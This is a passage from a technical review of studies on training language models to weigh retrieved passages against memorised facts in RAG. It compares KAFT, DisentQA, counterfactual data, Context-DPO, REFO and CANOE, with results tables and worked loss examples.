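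They also trained three of the smaller models on the relevant documents while updating only the attention modules or only the feed-forward modules, which researchers associate with stored facts. Compared with feed-forward training, attention training raised accuracy by 2.2 to 9.0 points with supporting documents and lowered it by 5.9 to 12.0 points with misleading ones. This is better evidence than Lee's measurements that attention matters, because the researchers changed which weights could learn and saw the behaviour change.

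### Mixing and routing

Most applications need a model that can answer questions both with and without a passage, so training data usually mixes the two kinds of example. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and raised the share with passages from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. As the share increased, scores with a passage generally rose and scores without one declined slightly, and an even mix gave the best balance between the two.

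Two separate models, one trained with passages and one without, did even better than a single model trained on a mix of both. Prompts that contained a passage went to the first model, and the rest went to the second. Over nine datasets, tested with and without passages, this routing averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the single model. With LoRA, which lets the two models share most of their weights, routing averaged 54.5, compared with 53.0 for mixed training.

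A gain of 1.1 points is modest given the work of maintaining a second model. Some of the gain may reflect more training, because the specialists saw more examples of each kind than a single model did in the fixed-size mixtures.

The rule is also of little use to a RAG system that always inserts passages, because every question would go to the same model. If the retriever returns only the article about Norvale's ferries, the system needs to detect that the article doesn't help, but the rule checks only whether a passage is present. Lee and colleagues suggest training a router to decide whether the passage would improve the answer. Their tests assume reliable, relevant passages, but the advantage of training with passages shrank as they supplied more search results, up to 20. They suspect that irrelevant results misled the model.

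### Tracing claims in electronic design

Training only on relevant passages can make a model perform very badly when retrieval fails. *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation* (Oestreich, Bley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to expand an engineer's short request into a full project description. One request is for a spectrum analyser with a four-channel, 12-bit converter, and the target describes the analyser's modules, their specifications and the power supply.

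They trained five versions on the same requests and targets:

- without passages
- with relevant passages only
- with relevant and irrelevant passages, following a recipe called PA-RAG
- with noisy and irrelevant passages, which they call RAFT
- with all four conditions (no passages, relevant, irrelevant and noisy)

The relevant passages were the manufacturer's text that GPT-4o had used to write the target. The irrelevant passages were random chunks about other products, and the noisy sets could include both kinds.

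To score the results, the researchers built TriFEX, which breaks each response into subject-predicate-object claims, such as (regulator, maximum current, 5 A). A language model checks whether each claim appears in the reference description, the retrieved passages or the user's request. A claim may have several sources or none. The main score is F1 against the reference, which combines the share of the response's claims that are correct with the share of reference facts it covers.

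| Training | No passages | Relevant | Irrelevant | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.3 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| Without passages | 68.3 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Relevant only | 64.9 | 66.1 | **31.7** | 61.9 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 67.5 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| Noisy and irrelevant | 64.8 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| All four | 69.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.8 |

When the passages were irrelevant, the version trained only on relevant passages scored 27.5 points lower than the untuned model. It took 38.8% of its claims from those passages, compared with 9.5% for the untuned model and about 3% for the versions trained on irrelevant text. The share of claims that matched the user's request fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. The model had apparently learned to describe whatever product the passages were about, even if the user had asked for something else.

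Standard text metrics didn't reflect the failure. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference, rose by 3.8 points. ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences, rose by 0.6, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings, didn't change. Oestreich and colleagues suggest that the responses kept the wording of a typical project description, so the false specifications had little effect on these scores.

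The version trained in all four conditions scored highest in three of the four tests, but it also trained for twice as many steps as the others. PA-RAG is a fairer comparison because it trained for the same number of steps as the relevant-only version. It scored higher than that version in every test, including the one with relevant passages, so adding irrelevant passages prevented the collapse without visibly lowering any score.

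TriFEX can also separate how much a model relies on memory from how accurate that memory is. The parametric rate (PR) is the share of claims found in neither the request nor the passages. Parametric knowledge precision (PKP) is the share of those claims that match the reference. An older measure, self-knowledge, multiplies the two:

SK = PKP × PR

Suppose a response has 100 claims, of which 60 come from memory and 45 of those are correct. PR, the share of claims that come from memory, is 0.60. PKP, the share of those that are correct, is 0.75. SK, the share of all claims that are both from memory and correct, is 0.45. If a retrieved passage covers half of the 60, and the same proportion of the remaining 30 is correct, PKP stays at 0.75 but PR falls to 0.30 and SK to 0.225, although the model knows as much as before. In the experiment, about 75% of the variation in SK between retrieval conditions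 came from PR and 19% from PKP. Anyone who uses SK to measure forgetting could therefore mistake better use of passages for a loss of knowledge.

The judge agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of attributions, and each test condition had 128 examples, so gaps of one or two points mean little. That error rate can't plausibly explain the collapse, though.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts

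Language models begin to learn how to balance memory against passages during pretraining, before any instruction tuning. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They varied the training documents and tested whether the models could recall these facts, whether they could read the same kinds of facts about a new person from a passage, and which they followed when a passage conflicted with memory.

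| Training documents | Reading about new people | Preferred source in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Each person described once | Not learned | Memory |
| Each person described twice | Learned | Passage |
| Twice, with 1% of facts wrong the first time | Learned, then falls to 31.5% | Passage early, memory later |
| The same, with some people far more common | 84.0% | Memory for common people, passage for rare ones |

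When a document describes someone twice, the model can predict the second description by copying from the first. Copying works whoever is being described, so the model learns to do it before it has memorised many individual facts. If 1% of the first descriptions contain errors, copying sometimes fails, and a model that has memorised the correct fact can predict better by ignoring the text. But the model then relies on the text less during training and starts to lose the ability to use it. Including people who rarely appear in the training data prevents this, because the model never memorises the facts about them well enough to do without the text.

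Kim and colleagues also shifted the balance after pretraining, with 500 steps of training on documents about 1,000 people. Clean documents made a model rely more on the passage, and documents with errors made it rely more on facts it had learned with high confidence. They suggest including more errors in the training data when an application searches the open web, and fewer when it uses curated legal or medical databases. The first suggestion has a drawback for RAG, because a model can have high confidence in an outdated fact, and this training would make it more likely to answer "Okafor" despite a correct news report. The evidence for both suggestions comes from eight-layer models and invented facts.

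### Why the decline in ordinary tuning is compatible with these gains

Kim and colleagues also tested two real models before and after instruction tuning on TULU. Pythia-6.9B followed the passage in 5% of conflicts before tuning and 78% after, and OLMo-7B went from 39% to 72%. Goyal and colleagues, whose experiments also included Pythia-6.9B and TULU, found that context reliance fell, but from a peak early in tuning. A model can lose much of its early gain and still finish well above where it began. Kim's comparison couldn't show such a peak because it covered only the first and last versions of each model. The prompts also differed, which can easily change the size of the effect.

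Lee's study has the same limitation. It compares only finished models, so context reliance could also have risen and then fallen during training with passages, and still ended higher than in the model trained without them.

The findings on the content of the passages are harder to reconcile. Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples whose passages agree with what the model already knows. But *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* reports the best results with its original data, which it describes as closely aligned with the model's knowledge. Training on this data gave an average of 59.2 across the 11 datasets, compared with 53.6 for counterfactual data and 49.1 for data about invented subjects.

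A model can need a passage even when the passage agrees with what it has already learned, which may explain why these results conflict. For example, a model may have learned that a film came out in 2016 but be unable to predict a sentence that gives the exact date, the studio and two of the actors. In Self-RAG's data, each passage comes just before the sentence it supports, so it can help the model predict such details even when it contradicts nothing the model has learned. In Goyal's examples, the model could predict the answer from the question alone. The 11 datasets also mostly test reading, so their average is weak evidence of how a model handles passages that contradict what it has learned. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how predictable their responses were without the passages, so this explanation is untested on their data.

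The other experiments support the idea that a model learns to use a passage when the passage makes the target easier to predict. When Uzunoglu and colleagues changed only the relevance of the documents, the models' reliance on them changed too. In a further test on small models, adding worked examples to the prompt made the models rely on them more for simple operations on bits and strings. This did not happen for digit arithmetic, where using the examples was apparently no easier than learning the rule.

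## Does training on passages that contradict memory work, and does it carry over to facts that have changed?

Fine-tuning on counterfactual passages makes models much more likely to follow other edited passages. Researchers have hardly tested whether it also helps with facts that have really changed. The argument for the method is that if a model learns to use a passage when the passage makes the target easier to predict, it should learn most when its memory points to the wrong answer.

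### How KAFT builds its training data

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which trains a model to rank its sources of information:

relevant passage > the model's memory > irrelevant passage

A passage is relevant only if it logically implies an answer to the question. Let q be the question, c the passage, M the original model and M′ the tuned one. The goal is

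M′(c + q) = the passage's answer, if c is relevant

M′(c + q) = M(q), if c is irrelevant

An irrelevant passage should leave the model's closed-book answer unchanged. The prompt doesn't state whether the passage is relevant, so the model has to judge this from the text. Each training target ends with a label stating that judgement.

One training question asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The table shows the target for each kind of passage.

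| Passage | Target |
|---|---|
| Relevant: the ministers met in Hungary | "Hungary (from context)" |
| Counterfactual: the ministers met in Russia | "Russia (from context)" |
| Irrelevant | The original model's closed-book answer, then "(irrelevant context)" |
| None | The original model's closed-book answer, then "(empty context)" |

Li and colleagues got the false answer by giving a T5 model a prompt that began "Let's play a game of writing fake answers". The prompt listed examples, such as Richard D. Fairbank in place of Jeff Bezos as head of Amazon, and ended with the Warsaw Pact question and a blank. T5 filled the blank with "Russia". A program discarded false answers that were too long or too similar to the real one, then replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia".

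The closed-book answers differ between models, so each model needs its own training set. They can also be wrong or out of date, like "Okafor" in the Norvale example. To limit this problem, KAFT lets the model decline to answer from memory, in which case the target is "unsure", and samples more heavily from questions that the model answered correctly. Counterfactual passages make up only about 5% of the training examples, according to the published sampling weights.

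### What KAFT achieved

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM, a 2022 family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. They compared KAFT with "noisy fine-tuning", which trains a model to give the true answer whether or not the passage supports it. The main test used TriviaQA questions that all five models could answer from memory before fine-tuning, each paired with a counterfactual passage.

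The largest PaLM gave the passage's answer 24 times as often after KAFT as after noisy fine-tuning. The ratio is that large partly because noisy fine-tuning worked so badly: the model trained that way can't have followed the passage more than about 4% of the time. But KAFT was also the only fine-tuning method that consistently did better than the original models. A T5 trained with KAFT beat UnifiedQA v2, a model of similar size trained on 20 question-answering datasets, so adding more ordinary training data doesn't achieve the same result.

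With irrelevant passages, the largest KAFT model avoided copying an answer from the passage 6 times as often as the noisy model and 1.6 times as often as the original model. The test counts a success whenever the passage contains fewer than half of the answer's words, whether or not the answer is true. For example, one question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage is about Norman art in Britain. The noisy model copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage, while the KAFT model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)". That answer counts as a success although it is apparently a guess. The label at least shows the reader that the passage doesn't support it.

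Training on false answers could also have taught the models falsehoods. To check, Li and colleagues asked the training questions again without passages. The largest PaLM gave the false training answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training. The biggest increase was in the smaller T5, from 6.1% to 7.2%. These small increases fit Lee and colleagues' finding that a model is less likely to memorize a false answer when the training passage supports that answer.

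In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted KAFT's four kinds of example to newer models. On Natural Questions, with a mix of supporting, counterfactual and irrelevant passages, a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did as well as an untuned 32-billion-parameter one. Their scoring rewards KAFT's order of priorities, since when the passage is irrelevant it counts the model's answer from memory as correct.

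### Mismatched targets without any false passages

Ordinary training examples can cause much of a model's failure to follow passages. Li and colleagues trained models without any counterfactual passages and varied how carefully they matched targets to passages. The table shows how often, in percent, these models followed a counterfactual passage.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
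| True answer as the target, whatever the passage | 15 | 37 |
| KAFT targets; a passage is relevant if it contains the answer's exact words | 20 | 51 |
| KAFT targets; stricter test of relevance | 33 | 54 |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

The stricter test also required the passage to share words with the question and to pass a model's check for whether one text implies another. Some TriviaQA passages probably still contained the answer without supporting it, because a search system had collected them.

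RA-DIT and RAFT mostly use targets like those in the table's top row, so they may make models less likely to follow a passage that contradicts memory. Training on a target that neither the passage nor memory supports rewards the model for ignoring the passage, while KAFT's target is an answer the model already gives.

Ding and colleagues found that mismatched documents hardly affected ordinary question answering. Both results can be true, because ordinary tests rarely use passages that contradict the model's memory. A developer could therefore train on mismatched targets, see good benchmark scores and not notice the damage.

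The rise from 15% to 52% probably overstates the effect of the targets alone, because the last step removes TriviaQA, the dataset that supplied the test questions. A model that has never trained on TriviaQA has had less chance to memorise its answers, which would also make its memory easier to override. The first three rows avoid this problem, and in them PaLM's figure rises from 15% to 33%.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages from lower and lower in the search results, so that fewer passages contained the answer. The less often the training passages contained it, the more often the model later answered from memory. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly eliminated answering from memory. But in Li and colleagues' tests, models trained only on helpful passages lost the most robustness to irrelevant ones, because their training included none.

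### Which memories does the training override?

Longpre and colleagues proposed counterfactual training a year before KAFT. They took the Natural Questions training set and, for each retrieved passage that contained the answer, added a copy with the answer swapped, which enlarged the set by a quarter. The table shows T5's results before and after the addition, in percent.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Correct with the original passage |
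|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Training on the swapped passages almost eliminated answers from memory and also improved reading of ordinary passages on new questions. The 7.1-point gain on unfamiliar answers is the most encouraging result, because those passages are true.

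But the low starting ratio for unfamiliar answers suggests that most of the memory the training suppressed came from fine-tuning. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also concludes that the effect comes almost exclusively from fine-tuning. Outdated facts usually come from pretraining, so KAFT's test is more relevant to them, because it uses questions the original models could already answer.

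### Giving both answers

*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. This would work well for facts that have changed. Given the report of the handover at Norvale, the model could answer "Lind" from the passage and "Okafor" from memory, and the user would see that something had changed.

DisentQA trains on questions paired with true, counterfactual, empty or unrelated passages. The target for the passage answer is "unanswerable" when the passage is empty or unrelated. The target for the memory answer is always the dataset's original answer, which may train the model to produce facts it never learned. KAFT instead uses the model's own closed-book answer.

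To see what each kind of example contributes, the researchers also trained versions that give only the passage answer. These are the results for the 11-billion-parameter T5, in percent.

| Training passages | True passage: correct | Counterfactual passage: follows it | Unrelated passage: "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| True and counterfactual | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| True, empty and unrelated | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
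| All four | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

Each addition makes the other more effective. Without counterfactual examples, the model rarely recognised unrelated passages, even after training on more than 85,000 of them. Manual checks of the two-answer version suggest why. Whenever it failed, it gave the same answer twice, usually from memory. Counterfactual examples correct this because their passage answer and memory answer have to differ.

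Asking the model for both answers hardly changed the accuracy of its passage answers, which were correct for 78.1% of true passages and 84.9% of counterfactual ones. Its memory answers were much less accurate. With no passage, 31.1% were correct, falling to 7.4% for questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning data. The memory answers also varied with the passage, which they shouldn't do if they come purely from memory. When a passage was edited to name Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both its passage answer and its memory answer.

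The fully trained model did better on false passages than on true ones. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may detect the slightly unnatural text of an edited passage. If so, it partly learned to follow passages that look edited, which wouldn't help with a real news report. The scoring requires an exact match, which could also explain some of the gap. An edit puts the same wording everywhere in the passage, while a true passage may use "Napoleon" where the reference answer is "Napoleon Bonaparte".

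The tests are easy in other ways. Every relevant passage contains the answer, every swapped answer is a named entity, and the unrelated passages are on completely different subjects. A passage on a related subject that didn't contain the answer would be harder for a model to reject.

### Better false passages, and more of them

A language model can write a coherent false passage from scratch, which avoids the traces that editing leaves. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, asked Google's PaLM 2 to write 24 passages and answers for each TriviaQA question. They kept the false answers that were supported by their passages. For example, Shirley Conran wrote *Lace*, *Savages* and several other novels named in one question, but PaLM 2 wrote a fluent biography that credits them to Judy Blume.

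The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 19,327 examples with false passages and compared it with one trained on the original TriviaQA, which is about four times as large. On six other question-answering datasets with ordinary passages, the model trained on false passages had an average F1 of 65.7, and the other model 62.4. The first model did worse on TriviaQA itself (81.7 against 85.2), but a model trained on both sets scored 85.3 on TriviaQA and averaged 65.3 on the other six datasets.

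Some of that gain came from PaLM 2's writing rather than from the falsehoods. Training on true passages that PaLM 2 wrote for about 10,000 of the same questions gave an average score of 63.6, which accounts for 1.2 of the 3.3 points. The remaining 2.1 points are evidence that training on false passages improves reading comprehension on other datasets, although the larger size of the false set may also have contributed. None of these tests uses passages that contradict the model's memory.

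The study also found an example where TriviaQA's own answer was out of date, so training on "true" answers can teach a model to give an old answer.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, went back to editing passages to produce much more data. Their program replaces names, dates and places in passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA with others from a bank of 76,953. It produced 99,094 examples from 174,640 questions.

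The authors have not yet trained a model on the data, so there is no evidence that it works. Some of the printed examples show why it might not. One passage now says that the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and calls Chicago's baseball team the Amritsar White Sox. In another example, the target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the quoted passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. If the full passage reads the same way, training on this example would reward a model for ignoring it.

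Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples in an audit passed every check. All 200 came from the SQuAD half, and the checks covered only whether the new name was present, the old name was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable. An AI agent carried out the whole project, from idea to draft, under human supervision.

The dataset contains no irrelevant passages, so a model trained on it alone would learn that the answer is always in the text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on helpful passages learned the same thing, which made them easy to mislead. The dataset does include the original passages, so a trainer could mix those in and use passages from other questions as irrelevant ones.

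### Other kinds of conflict

Training on counterfactual question answering doesn't seem to teach models a general habit of putting the prompt before memory. Goyal and colleagues added entity-swapped Natural Questions passages to two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and TULU. In Alpaca, where the additions equalled 10% of the original data, context reliance improved clearly on false biographies, which resemble the added passages, but not on the test that asks for a famous quotation with a different last word. In TULU, where the additions were only 1%, they helped little even on the biographies, and context reliance still declined during training.

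The Alpaca model also got worse at ordinary reading, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues reason that SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while the added examples train the model away from factual answers. Köksal and colleagues found the opposite effect, as their model scored higher on SQuAD after training on false passages alone (81.7 against 79.6). Their passages were coherent, which may explain the difference, since a swapped name leaves clues to the old answer that the model must learn to ignore. This is a guess, because no study has compared the two kinds of passage in the same general instruction mix. Researchers still train on edited passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for example, adds ConFiQA to its training data to counter the decline that Goyal and colleagues found.

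A harder kind of conflict requires the model to combine a new fact with what it remembers. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model must override its memory that Paris is in France while still using its memory that the tower is in Paris.

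They fine-tuned GPT-4o, now several generations old, on 160 worked examples of such reasoning and tested it on yes-or-no questions about causes. Accuracy rose from between 60% and 75% to about 90% when the premise only added information, but stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted what the model knew. The training set was tiny, and some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. For example, one item states that excessive rain makes deserts expand and asks whether excessive rain helps cacti grow, and a reader might reasonably say no.

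Yamin and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which removes any effect of a commercial model's other training. They fine-tuned these models on two-step questions with a new premise that changed the first step, changed the second or was irrelevant. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is the correct answer when the premise changes the second step. They never learned to ignore irrelevant premises reliably, although these made up a third of the training examples. Fine-tuning on a new task without conflicts reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the obstacle. Mixing the same counterfactual questions into pretraining brought accuracy close to 100% on all three kinds of premise.

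This matters for RAG because a changed fact has consequences that the retrieved passage may not mention. Suppose a user asks where the head of Norvale went to university, and the retriever returns the report of Lind's appointment. The model has to take Lind's name from the report and recall where Lind studied. KAFT would classify the report as irrelevant because it doesn't imply an answer, and would therefore train the model to give its closed-book answer, which is Okafor's university.

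### Facts that really changed

None of these studies tests a counterfactually trained model on facts that changed after its pretraining. Longpre and colleagues say their method encourages generalisation to changing information, but they tested it only on swapped answers and ordinary questions from Natural Questions and NewsQA. Li and colleagues give the yearly change of English football champions as a reason for KAFT, but test it on made-up answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* comes a little closer by taking substitute answers from SituatedQA, whose questions have different answers at different times or places. It uses only 55 such questions, and inserts the answers into existing passages instead of supplying updated documents.

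Liu, Cao and Li (2026) provide suitable test questions in *RAG or Learning?*. Their data covers changes in ten areas, such as company leadership and sports transfers, from January 2024 to October 2025, with a date for each fact. The world's richest person, for example, changed six times in the data, so the right answer depends on the date the question asks about. They report that ordinary RAG and several training-based methods struggle with these questions. But the training methods they discuss, such as continual fine-tuning and knowledge editing, put new facts into the weights rather than teaching a model to follow passages.

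Liu, Cao and Li also propose a retrieval method, Chronos, that takes dates into account. It scores each stored fact by

α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ / τ)

where Δ is the time between the fact's date and the period in question, τ sets how quickly older facts lose value, and α balances the two terms. Suppose a user asks who ran Norvale in June. A January record naming Okafor has a similarity of 0.85 and a March record naming Lind has 0.80. With α at 0.5 and τ at three months, Okafor's record scores 0.52 and Lind's 0.58. Similarity alone would have put the old record first.

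Training on counterfactual passages doesn't teach a model to choose between old and current versions of a fact, because each example has a single correct answer in its passage and no competing version. Search systems often return both versions. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, adding an old passage to a current one lowered the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%.

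*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models on questions about documents that changed between 1969 and 2025, comparing their answers from memory, from the correct documents and from retrieved ones. It deliberately uses models whose pretraining covers the whole period, so it can show how well they handle successive versions of a document, but not how they handle a change absent from their pretraining data.

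There are reasons to expect counterfactual training to carry over to facts that have changed. A real report is coherent and usually dated, and it doesn't contain nonsensical names like "Amritsar White Sox". If a model can learn to accept a clumsy false passage, it should more easily accept a well-written true one.

Real reports of a change could be harder than the training passages, however, because they usually name the old holder as well as the new one, as in "Lind succeeds Okafor". KAFT and *Faithfulness-QA* replace every mention of the old answer, so their models get no practice with passages that contain both. Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept a wrong answer more often when it appeared in the document, so practice might help most with such passages.

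A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same questions, using true passages for one copy and counterfactual passages for the other. They could then test both copies and the untuned model on facts that changed after pretraining, with current documents in the prompt. The questions should concern well-known facts, because when a real document contradicts a weaker memory, untuned models already follow the document most of the time, which would leave little room for training to help.

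## Do preference training, reinforcement learning or prompting do better than supervised fine-tuning?

Preference training usually makes a model follow conflicting passages more often than supervised fine-tuning does, but the difference is much smaller than the best-known comparison, in the Context-DPO paper, suggests. Supervised fine-tuning had almost no effect in that comparison. KAFT had already achieved large gains with supervised fine-tuning on similar data, so the poor result was probably due more to the Context-DPO experiment than to the method.

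### Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues used templates to produce two responses to each edited passage in ConFiQA, their benchmark of passages that conflict with real facts. The "faithful" response gives reasoning and an answer based on the passage, while the "stubborn" response bases both on the real facts. For the question about the head of state of Bobby Moore's country, the faithful answer is Željko Komšić and the stubborn answer is Charles III.

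Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the faithful response. The loss for one pair is

L(θ) = − log σ( β · log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt, made up of the edited passage and the question.
- y_w is the faithful response (w for "winning") and y_l the stubborn one (l for "losing").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to a response.
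- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training.
- β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes from that copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt contains the news report about Norvale, and the model at first gives "Lind" a probability of 0.30 and "Okafor" 0.60. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises "Lind" to 0.60 and lowers "Okafor" to 0.20, then with β set to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.34.

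Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful response would also make "Lind" more likely, but its loss has no separate term for the stubborn response. DPO also concentrates on the words that differ between the two responses. Both responses about Moore begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of", and this opening cancels out of the DPO loss because it changes both ratios equally. The supervised loss includes those words, along with stock phrases such as "So the final answer is".

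The table shows how often each version gave the passage's answer on ConFiQA's single-fact questions (P_c, in percent). The better prompt attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

| Model | Untrained | Better prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
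| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The prompt achieved about half of DPO's gain for Llama 2 and two-thirds for Qwen2, without any training. On Llama 2's multi-step questions it came within about 2 points of DPO. But it made Llama 3 slightly worse, so developers would need to test it on each model.

DPO also helped on edited Natural Questions passages, which were not in its training data. The four models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time after DPO, compared with 78% to 87% with the prompt and 51% to 61% with neither.

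### Why did supervised fine-tuning barely help?

Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning fails to generalise the goal of faithfulness, and that comparing pairs of responses conveys it better. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the supervised training run probably hardly changed the models. Across four models and three sets of questions, it changed P_c by at most 2.1 points, even though the training responses came from the same benchmark as the test. A model that had learned to write those responses would have scored far higher. The description of this baseline gives the format of its data but not the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, either of which could have been too low.

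The format of the answers may also have favoured DPO. P_c excludes any response that mentions the original answer, so a model can raise its score by saying less. After DPO, 64.7% of Llama 2's single-fact responses were exactly the passage's answer, up from 0.5%. The better prompt had a similar effect (54.7%), but supervised fine-tuning did not (0.4%). The change after DPO is odd, since the responses it rewarded were full sentences.

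Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, scored the same benchmark by checking whether the response contained the passage's answer. On single-fact questions, the untrained Llama-3-8B scored 81.9% and the Context-DPO version 89.6%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 34 under Bi's scoring. On questions where the passage changes every link in a chain of facts, the gain was still large (33.7% to 71.7%). Context-DPO works, but the size of its benefit on single-fact questions depends heavily on how the tester prompts and scores the model.

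Supervised fine-tuning did much better in a later study. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 10,000 synthetic examples, half with counterfactual passages. It compared supervised fine-tuning on this data with Context-DPO and with CANOE, the paper's own reinforcement learning method. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. In the first three tests, the passages are false, and the answer they give counts as correct.

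| Test and model | Untrained | Supervised | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Edited Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Edited Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| FaithEval, false passages, Llama-3-8B | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
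| FaithEval, false passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 70.5 |
| Ordinary search results, Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary search results, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 50.2 |

On ConFiQA, supervised fine-tuning came within 3 points of Context-DPO for both models. Its training facts came from the same popular Wikipedia pages and the same 41 kinds of relation as ConFiQA, so, like Context-DPO, it had an advantage on that test. On ordinary search results, supervised fine-tuning halved Llama 3's accuracy, while Context-DPO lowered it by only 1 point. DPO's main advantage here may be that it damages other skills less. Both methods lowered scores on FaithEval's multiple-choice questions, so neither taught the models to follow passages in general.

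DPO doesn't need edited passages. REFO starts with ordinary passages from a search dataset and has the model answer each question with and without its passage. The answer written with the passage becomes the preferred one if a separate model scores it as clearly more faithful. Later rounds use the current model's answer as the preferred one over the previous model's in the same way. After this training, Llama-3-8B scored 93.4% on single-fact ConFiQA questions, compared with 89.6% for Context-DPO, which had trained on that benchmark. On questions with several changed facts, REFO did slightly better than Context-DPO with Llama 3 but worse with Qwen2.5-7B (43.2% against 47.0%).

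Wang, Tang and colleagues also tested ChatQA, the supervised recipe for answering from documents, on knowledge conflicts. Its Llama 3 version followed edited Natural Questions passages 67.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for Meta's instruction-tuned model. But ChatQA did better when the passage changed several linked facts (56.8% against 33.7%). Training a model to answer from documents therefore doesn't reliably make it follow a document that contradicts its memory.

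### Rewarding faithful answers

Supervised fine-tuning and Context-DPO use responses that someone has prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward scores them. Most of the methods here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

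Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model reads the report about Norvale and answers eight times, earning a reward of 1 for "Lind" and 0 for "Okafor". If two attempts say "Lind", each of them has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six that say "Okafor" has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight say "Okafor", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

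CANOE has the model reason first, then write a long answer and a short one. It adds up three rewards, each worth 0 or 1:

- The accuracy reward requires the short answer to match the passage's answer.
- The proxy reward requires the long answer to be informative enough that the model can find the correct short answer from it, with the passage removed.
- The format reward requires the response to have all three parts.

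Si and colleagues added the proxy reward because they found that rewarding short answers alone taught models to copy pieces of the passage. GPT-4o scored the quality of Llama 3's long answers at 23.5 with ordinary GRPO, 79.7 with CANOE and 64.3 for the untrained model. Counterfactual passages also helped, as replacing them with true ones lowered average accuracy on short answers from 73.1% to 67.8%, still above the untrained model's 51.9%.

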